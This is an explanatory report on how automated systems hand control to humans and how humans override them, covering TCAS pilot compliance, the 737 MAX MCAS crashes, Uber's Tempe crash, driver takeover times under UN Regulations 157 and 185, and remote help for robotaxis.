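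The rule has exceptions for crews too. The FAA guidance in force in 2002 let pilots decline an order if following it would endanger the flight or if they could definitely see the aircraft that had triggered it. The second exception is risky because a crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft. According to the guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

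### How often pilots follow the orders

The best recent measurements come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, by Eurocontrol analysts Michalski and Drozdowski (2022). They used 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 first TCAS orders that lasted at least 8 seconds and judged pilots' responses by two methods.

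| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed required. If a crew climbing fast gets an order to level off and is still climbing 8 seconds later, the method counts the response as opposite, even if the climb is already slowing. The second method allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and then checks whether the vertical speed has changed enough. It reflects what pilots do more fairly, and the 34 per cent does not mean that a third of crews defied TCAS. IATA planned to use the second method in its monitoring from 2025.

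Even so, only 55 per cent of responses were adequate under the more generous method. Crews followed even fewer of the orders to climb (about 30 per cent) or descend (about 34 per cent). The cases closest to Überlingen were the 38 in which an aircraft in level flight suddenly got such an order. After 8 seconds, two crews were following the order and 24 had not responded. The sample is small, and because radar tracking lags by a few seconds, some of those 24 crews may have responded late rather than not at all.

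Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots fail to comply. A EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, found that pilots did not follow 15 per cent of orders, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. Pilots probably under-report the problem, since those who respond too weakly may not realise it. Seeing the other aircraft does not explain every case, because the radar study found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to spot the other aircraft in time.

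Compliance appears to matter for safety, although few encounters were close enough to test this. In those that were, the average vertical distance between the aircraft was 407 feet when crews followed an order to descend (four cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (two cases).

### Autopilots that fly the order

One response to poor compliance is to let the autopilot carry out the collision warning's order. Ordinarily, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly it automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. These aircraft move out of danger unless the pilots override the autopilot.

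Disagreement can persist even when the aircraft responds to a collision warning automatically. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment with pilots in which an automatic response made full compliance more common overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" orders. These orders take the aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because this can look like it will cause a collision.

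Airbus describes a second function, which reduces the number of unnecessary TCAS orders in congested airspace by slowing the climb or descent earlier. About 65 per cent of the orders in the radar study were to level off. Most such orders come when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that height. TCAS extends the present path in a straight line and does not take the assigned height into account. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute covers 1,225 feet in 35 seconds, so its projected path reaches the other aircraft even though the crew is about to level off. An order given in these circumstances is close to a nuisance activation.

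### ACAS X and the optimised table

TCAS logic consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand and amended as problems appeared. For its planned successor, ACAS X, engineers instead specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the best action for every situation in advance. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed this approach for the FAA.

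A situation includes the vertical gap between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally and any order already in force. A collision has an enormous cost, an order a small one, and a reversal something in between. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards, second by second:

expected cost of an action = its immediate cost + average cost of the situations that may follow, assuming the best action in each

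It stores the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the action with the lowest expected penalty.

Suppose a system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 10 points to issuing an order (both numbers are invented). If waiting another second leaves a 0.05 per cent chance of collision and an immediate order would cut it to 0.01 per cent, the expected penalty is 5 points for waiting and 11 for issuing the order, so the system waits. If the chances are instead 0.4 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the expected penalties are 40 and 20, so the system issues the order.

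ACAS X can avoid many needless alerts without alerting later in every case. In its developers' simulations, it produced fewer alerts than TCAS and a lower risk of collision. Those results depend on how well the simulated encounters and pilots match real ones. Its large lookup table is also harder to inspect than a written rule, so engineers have to check it by testing huge numbers of encounters.

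Engineers set penalties that determine how cautious ACAS X is. A higher penalty for alerts means fewer interruptions and somewhat more risk. The optimisation can also allow for pilots who respond late, but if the pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, ACAS X still depends on both crews following its orders.

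## The Boeing 737 MAX and an override that came too late

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automatic system called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading, and the pilots needed to stop it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The cockpit had switches that could disconnect MCAS, and another crew had used them successfully on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed.

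### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already steep. If the angle becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose lift. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing added MCAS to counter the nose-up tendency.

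MCAS changed the aircraft's trim by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's tilt balances the aircraft so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The tilt is measured on a scale from 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17, and the Ethiopian crew took off at 5.6. MCAS tilted the stabiliser towards nose-down if a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

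The aircraft has a vane on each side that turns with the airflow to measure angle of attack, but MCAS acted on the reading from one vane without comparing it with the other. A full activation lasted 9 or 10 seconds and moved the stabiliser by about 2.5 units. If a pilot interrupted it with the trim switches and the reading was still high, MCAS started again 5 seconds later.

Repeating the movement makes sense when the danger is real, because the angle of attack falls as the nose drops and the cycle ends. But a broken vane can give a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS could keep activating until the stabiliser reached the end of its range. Two full, uncorrected activations would move it there from a setting of 4.6 units.

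### The override on paper

Pilots had three controls to counter unwanted trim. Thumb switches on the control wheel ran the trim motor in either direction and interrupted MCAS until its next activation. Two cut-out switches disconnected the motor. This stopped MCAS for as long as they stayed off, but it also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a trim wheel by hand.

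The crew could therefore override MCAS, but an override with the thumb switches lasted only 5 seconds. To stop MCAS permanently and leave the aircraft balanced, they had to bring the stabiliser back with the thumb switches and then cut off its motor. Pulling on the control column did not stop MCAS. The Ethiopian captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force (equivalent to lifting 41 kilograms) by the end of the first activation, which ran for its full 9 seconds.

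### The crew that stopped it

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left vane on the Lion Air aircraft. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the left reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain turned off the motor with the cut-out switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

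Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who wanted to know why this crew had coped and the next had not. A third pilot in the cockpit may be one reason. According to The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019), two people familiar with the investigation said that an off-duty pilot in the spare seat had diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. He did not have to fly, use the radio or read checklists. An extra pilot does not always prevent an accident, as the Überlingen collision showed.

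The Jakarta flight shows that the override worked and that ordinary airline pilots could carry it out, but it is weak evidence that two busy pilots would find it without help.

The crew's success also did little for the people on the next flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, records that the crew logged disagreeing speed and height readings and a warning light. The entry did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-out switches, so the next crew could not learn the remedy from it. Engineers in Jakarta flushed part of the system that measures air pressure, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m. It took off less than four hours later with the same fault.

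### Lion Air 610

The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted at 23:20:35 UTC (6.20 a.m. in Jakarta). Within 40 seconds the first officer had reported that the speed readings disagreed, and then that the altitude readings did too. At 23:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and the stabiliser started moving nose-down, which it did for about 10 seconds. The captain began trimming the nose back up 11 seconds after the movement started.

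He also had the flaps extended again, which should have kept MCAS from activating. Once they reached position 5, the only automatic trim movements lasted a second or two. But MCAS was largely unknown before this accident, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, so the crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim. At 23:24:52 the flaps began to retract, with no discussion on the voice recorder. The first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took him more than a minute to find.

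MCAS resumed at 23:25:27. In the next five and a half minutes it activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. The captain asked a flight attendant to bring an engineer to the cockpit. At 23:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline does not record him telling the first officer how much he had been trimming.

The first officer said "I have control" at 23:30:54. Over the next minute he trimmed nose-up in bursts of 1 to 4 seconds, while individual MCAS activations lasted up to 8 seconds. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 3.4, 1.3 and finally 0.3, and he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was OK. The flight data recording ended at 23:31:54. The stabiliser had kept moving in response to MCAS, so the cut-out switches cannot have been in the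 cut-out position.

### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered an expanded procedure for repeated nose-down trim caused by false angle-of-attack readings. It told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week reports that regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

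EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives this sequence.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left vane reading goes wrong and soon reaches 74.5 degrees; stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | Flaps are up; MCAS activates for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
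| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again; captain trims against it from 05:40:28 for 9 seconds | 2.3 at the end |
| 05:40:38 | Crew uses the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, without effect | 2.3 |
| 05:41:21 | Overspeed warning starts at 340 knots | 2.3 |
| 05:41:54 | First officer reports that trimming by hand is not working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Motor is on again; two very brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
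| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, suggested using the right switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. But when the crew used them, the stabiliser was still far below where it had been before MCAS intervened, and the thumb switches then stopped working. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

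The first officer tried the hand wheel at about 340 knots and reported within seconds that it was not working. The wheel moves the stabiliser mechanically, so the pilot has to overcome the force of the air on the tail. That force increases with the square of the speed, so it is about 85 per cent greater at 340 knots than at 250. Pulling on the column adds to the load on the stabiliser, which makes the wheel harder to turn. Easing the pull would have helped, but the nose would have dropped, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

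The speed kept rising partly because the engines stayed near take-off power. The false reading had also stopped valid commands from reaching the automatic throttle, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. The captain's display showed a speed lower than the true one.

Shortly before 05:43:11, somebody turned the trim motor back on, contrary to the procedure. By then the pilots had no other practical way to move the stabiliser. They had 10 seconds before MCAS activated again. A long press on the thumb switches might have brought the aircraft back into balance, but they made only two brief inputs.

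People can use an override only if they recognise the need for it, know which control to choose and can operate it in time. The Lion Air crew had more than nine minutes after the first activation but did not understand what was moving the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew identified the remedy within 35 seconds, but by the time they used it, high speed and the stabiliser's position had made its last step extremely hard.

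### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification depended on how pilots would respond, and the NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
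- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The guidance the NTSB quotes uses the phrase "immediate action" without giving a number of seconds. In the accidents, the captains began to trim 11 and 14 seconds after the start of the first activation. The Ethiopian crew took 38 seconds to reach the cut-out switches, and the Lion Air accident crew did not use them.

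Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But it did not simulate a failed vane, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no disagreeing speeds or heights, while the accident crews had all of these before MCAS first activated. The exercise was a reasonable test of whether pilots can correct a trim fault, but it could not show how long they would take to find that fault among several others.

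The mistake affected the design as well as the paperwork, because a hazard's classification determines how much protection regulators require in equipment, procedures and training. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct the fault quickly, which in effect made them one of the safeguards on a system that depended on a single sensor.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. The agency's chairman described a "gap" between the assumptions about how pilots would respond and what the crews experienced, Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included checking the same kind of assumption on other airliners, developing validated ways to test how pilots respond, and requiring displays that show pilots which action matters most. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found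 in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely operators were to make errors with a particular design.

### Should trained crews have managed?

There is a serious case that the pilots should have recovered the aircraft. They already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without pilot input, and it included the cut-out switches. The earlier Lion Air crew had used it. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots left the engines near take-off power despite an overspeed warning. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB told the Ethiopian investigators that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery.

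The final Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, and French investigators joined the Americans in criticising it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB also called the report's finding about missing MCAS information misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. The NTSB thinks a bird probably knocked off the vane, while EAIB points to earlier electrical faults that a bird could not explain.

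Training records also give the argument some support. In 2016 an examiner noted that the Lion Air first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, which pilots practise less when the autopilot does most of the flying. He had still passed his checks, so the airline could expect pilots like him on its flights.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, with continuous nose-down trim, but MCAS stopped after several seconds, stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, and then came back. The 737 also has an older system that moves the stabiliser automatically during manual flight, so a turning trim wheel was not in itself a sign of trouble. Missing information made the fault even harder for the Lion Air crew to handle. Euronews (2019) reported the Indonesian finding that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to MCAS malfunctions.

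The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A crew could have recovered the Ethiopian aircraft, and Boeing could still have been wrong to expect crews to do so reliably. Of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced the fault, only one landed, apparently with the help of a third pilot. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but a safeguard against a fatal fault has to work for nearly every crew. The pilots' errors help to explain the Ethiopian crash in particular, but they do not justify a design that required pilots to respond so well to one broken sensor.

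### How the redesign gives pilots more time

The Ethiopian crash led to a worldwide grounding of about 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways and revised the pilots' manuals and training.

First, MCAS now activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by up to 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, so the new logic would have kept MCAS off on both flights and the pilots would not have had to override it. The comparison cannot catch a fault that gives both sensors the same false reading, so the other changes still matter.

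Second, MCAS activates only once in response to a false angle of attack. A pilot who trims the nose back up has then dealt with the problem, rather than delaying the next activation by 5 seconds. The captain of Lion Air 610 had to repeat this correction 21 times, and the aircraft was lost soon after he handed control to someone who trimmed less. With a single activation, a handover would be much less dangerous.

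Third, MCAS is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. This limit is needed in addition to the second change because the Ethiopian captain was already pulling with 90 pounds of force after one activation. A pilot who instinctively pulls back can now hold the nose up before understanding the cause, which gives the crew time to read the checklist and trim.

Training reduces the time the crew needs, because pilots who know that MCAS exists can recognise it sooner. They can also learn to restore the trim before cutting off the motor. Practice is most useful when the simulator also reproduces the stick shaker and the false airspeed readings, which Boeing's original tests left out. These changes make it much less likely that a crew will have to depend on the hand wheel, which is still hard to turn at high speed.

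## Cars that ask the driver to take over

Boeing relied on trained pilots to correct a fault in MCAS, and carmakers similarly rely on ordinary drivers. How well this works depends on what the driver was supposed to be doing before the emergency. With driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct mistakes. With conditional automation, the car drives itself on certain roads, and the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The European Commission likewise distinguishes monitored from non-monitored driving.

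Under the UN rules on driver assistance, available in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible throughout. The rules acknowledge that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it improves, and may even come to think the car drives itself.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber hoped to eventually run its cars without drivers, but during tests an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did.

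| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her; the software classifies her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other" again; the software plans to steer around her |
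| 1.2 | Bicycle again, now in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was more than 100 metres away. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

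Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms, and a test car that braked hard for each one would have endangered the traffic behind. During the delay, the software did not brake while it checked the hazard, and the operator had a chance to take over. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

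When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg. If the brakes had immediately reached 7 metres per second per second, the hardest braking Uber allowed, the car would still have hit her, but at about 28 kilometres per hour instead of 63. Auto GCAS also waits to avoid nuisance activations, but it acts while a full recovery is still possible, whereas Uber's delay could last until it was too late to avoid a crash.

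The operator of the Uber test car had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up roughly a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive. A few months before the crash, the company had gone from two people in each test car to one.

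The operator was clearly at fault, but the design gave her almost no help. The software had been tracking something ahead for more than five seconds but alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so she was the only safeguard. After the crash, Uber removed its software's delay before emergency braking and left the Volvo's braking system on.

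### From the alert to driving again

A car with conditional automation has to notice that it needs help and call the driver in time. The driver then goes through five steps:

1. The driver hears, sees or feels the alert, and realises what it means.
2. The driver looks up from a phone or book to the road.
3. The driver puts down whatever they are holding, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals.
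4. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car asked for help.
5. The driver chooses what to do and brakes, steers or simply carries on.

These steps can overlap or happen in a different order. Taking the wheel is a practised movement that needs little thought, so drivers often do it before they understand the traffic. A driver who has stopped following the road while the car drives itself (the out-of-the-loop problem) has to work out what is happening from scratch.

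In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues measured how long people need to take in the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and indicate their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had nothing else to do and watched from the start of each clip, so a driver who first has to put down a laptop may need longer.

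Drivers also need time to hold a steady position in the lane after the automation switches off. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, this took around 35 to 40 seconds. If a car gives up control as soon as the driver touches the wheel, the driver may not yet be able to drive well.

### How long drivers take

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the car's request to the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or switching off the automation. The largest meta-analysis, by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019), combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

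Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Real takeovers may be rare, so drivers on the road probably have less recent practice and respond more slowly than drivers in the laboratory. The 2.72 seconds is an average of averages, so individual drivers vary more than these figures suggest.

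A simulator experiment published by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in 2017 shows how much individuals can differ. Twenty-six people travelled along a motorway at 70 miles per hour (113 kilometres per hour) in an automated car that occasionally asked them to take over. They watched the road in one condition and read a magazine in the other. There was no danger, so they could respond when they felt ready.

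The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds in the first group and 21 seconds in the second. These drivers might well have responded faster in an emergency, as the meta-analysis suggests, but they would then have had less time to look around before acting.

The spread of drivers' response times matters because a time limit based on the average is too short for slow drivers. Suppose ten drivers take 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 9 and 15 seconds. Their average is 5 seconds, but if the car allows only 5 seconds, two of them respond too late. Even a 10-second limit is too short for one of them. If another ten drivers had the same average but all took between 4 and 6 seconds, a 6-second limit would be enough. Even rare failures add up across a fleet. If 10,000 cars each issue one request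 a day and one driver in 100 is too slow, 100 drivers a day respond too late.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread tend to rise together, so a task that delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The car displayed a written warning to brake in half of the trials and gave no warning in the rest. The researchers recorded reaction times, but the paper analyses the participants' trust in the automation.

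The researchers analysed 50 of their 72 volunteers, after excluding sessions with technical problems and other irregularities. Trust fell after people saw the automation fail, and whether the car gave a warning had the largest effect on trust during the trials. Before the trials, 90 per cent had agreed at least slightly that they could resume control if necessary, but this measured their confidence rather than their ability. The participants were young, with a mean age of 25.7 years (standard deviation 5.1) and nobody over 39, so the results may not apply to older drivers.

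### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving cars that keep to a motorway lane without supervision. The original version limited them to 60 kilometres per hour. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The figures below come from the 2023 version, and the United Nations lists amendments in each year since.

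The regulation requires the car to handle sudden dangers itself. If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 metres per second per second or more, the car must brake or swerve. Takeover requests are for situations the system can't handle, such as a motorway exit, roadworks, bad weather or a failed sensor. If the situation can be foreseen, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond.

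A request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off. The car keeps driving in the meantime. Within 4 seconds it must make the request more insistent and, unless it is stationary, add vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops automatically, but it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop.

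At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 361 metres in those 10 seconds. The automatic stop should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second per second, which takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the car does not slow down earlier, it has to issue the request at least 524 metres before a motorway exit that it cannot handle. The driver can still take over during the stop, so has 19 seconds in all. That would have been enough for nearly all the responses in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest.

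A serious failure is harder to deal with because the driver has less time to prepare and the automation is less able to help. The car may start the automatic stop immediately, and it may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements.

The car also has to check that someone is available to respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of an available driver in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls. If it has not, it warns the driver immediately and, if the driver still does nothing, issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

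If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, warn for 15 seconds and then wait 10 more before it starts to stop. At full speed, it would travel about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because the system is supposed to be driving safely throughout. The Tempe car relied on its operator as the safeguard, so the same lapse would have left nobody to correct the software.

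### The right to override, and overriding by accident

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The car may reduce or ignore steering or pedal input that is about to cause a collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. In May 2026 the UK proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, according to *UN R157* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

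These exceptions make sense when a driver who has just woken steers towards a lorry in the next lane. They are harder to justify when a driver swerves to avoid debris that the sensors have missed. The driver needs the car to respond to the steering, but the software may detect only a swerve towards another vehicle. The regulation permits the car to suppress the driver's input in such a case but does not require it to.

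Drivers can also override the system by accident, for example by knocking the wheel with a knee or pressing a pedal while reaching for a bag. If the system then switched off, nobody would be driving. The regulation therefore requires steering input to exceed a set force and duration before it overrides the system. The off button needs similar protection, such as a double press.

A driver can override the car's speed control by braking harder than the car is braking, but the system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise the car keeps steering and asks the driver to take over.

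A high force threshold prevents accidents of this kind but slows down a driver who urgently needs to steer. The regulation therefore lets manufacturers require less force from an attentive driver. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or if their head is turned towards the driving task.

When a driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if the driver is also attentive. Holding the wheel while looking at a phone is not enough. An eye-tracking camera can confirm that the driver is looking, but not that the driver is aware of the surrounding traffic. In Lu's experiment, people needed to look for several seconds before they could say where the other cars were.

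Once the system is off, it must not hand over automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because that could leave the driver unsure who is in control. It can reduce its steering support gradually. Emergency braking must stay on, so the person who has taken over keeps the kind of protection that Uber had disabled.

### Regulation 185 and cars with nobody to ask

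Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorways. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two much broader texts on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. The two texts have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Countries that accept each other's vehicle approvals can use Regulation 185, while others, including those where manufacturers certify their own cars, can write the global regulation into national law.

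Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected, so late January 2027 is the earliest possible date.

The new rules distinguish between automated features that need a fallback user, a person who must resume control on request, and features that do not. AUTOCRYPT explains that if a feature needs a fallback user, the car must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop. A feature without a fallback user must do this without a driver's help, although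 some driverless cars can ask remote staff for advice.

Regulation 157 sets many of its limits in seconds. Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained this choice in a meeting record published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

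This approach suits the evidence on takeover times, because ten seconds may be more than enough for a driver who is looking out of the window and too short for one who is asleep. A manufacturer could justify a different limit for each use. But an approval authority then has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence covers slow drivers as well as typical ones, whereas a fixed minimum is crude but easy to check.

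### The danger of stopping in a live lane

An automatic stop can protect the people in the car when the system meets a situation it cannot handle, but it can also endanger the traffic behind. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021), which examined the original version of Regulation 157, limited to 60 km/h, acknowledged this risk when a car stops in its lane and called the automatic stop the "final option".

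If a driver travelling at 110 kilometres per hour first notices a stationary car 100 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second per second, the vehicle hits the stopped car at about 48 kilometres per hour. Hazard lights, which Regulation 157 requires from the start of the automatic stop, make the stopped car visible from further away.

The UK government proposed making it an offence for a driver not to respond to a request to take over. The threat of a penalty may discourage people from taking a nap or climbing into the back seat, but a driver who has had a stroke cannot respond, which is one reason for having an automatic stop.

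A car that can reach the hard shoulder is a better remedy. Under the 2023 version of Regulation 157, a car may exceed 60 kilometres per hour only if it can change lanes during an automatic stop. It must then choose the stopping place that minimises risk, given circumstances such as traffic, weather and any faults. Slower systems that cannot change lanes this way may still stop where they are.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the safe state that an automated system can reach within its own limits from the state that people should expect it to reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. A car that stops in a live lane beside an empty hard shoulder because its software cannot change lanes has reached the first state but not the second. If regulators judged cars only by what their software can do, a manufacturer could meet the standard more easily by building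 a less capable system.

The new UN rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. An authority that approves a car will therefore have to decide whether the car could reasonably have done better than stop in its lane.

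## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help during a blackout

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over. When its software can't confidently choose an action, the vehicle can stop, carry on, or send a question to a remote worker, who may be on another continent. In remote assistance, the worker gives advice while the vehicle stays in control, whereas in remote driving the worker steers and brakes.

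In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often staff help the vehicles, but several described the work in detail.

### What the remote person sees and can do

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, limits its remote staff to giving information and advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares them with the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers about an unusual road closure. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told the senator that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see the car's planned next move. The staff may then assess the scene or suggest a path.

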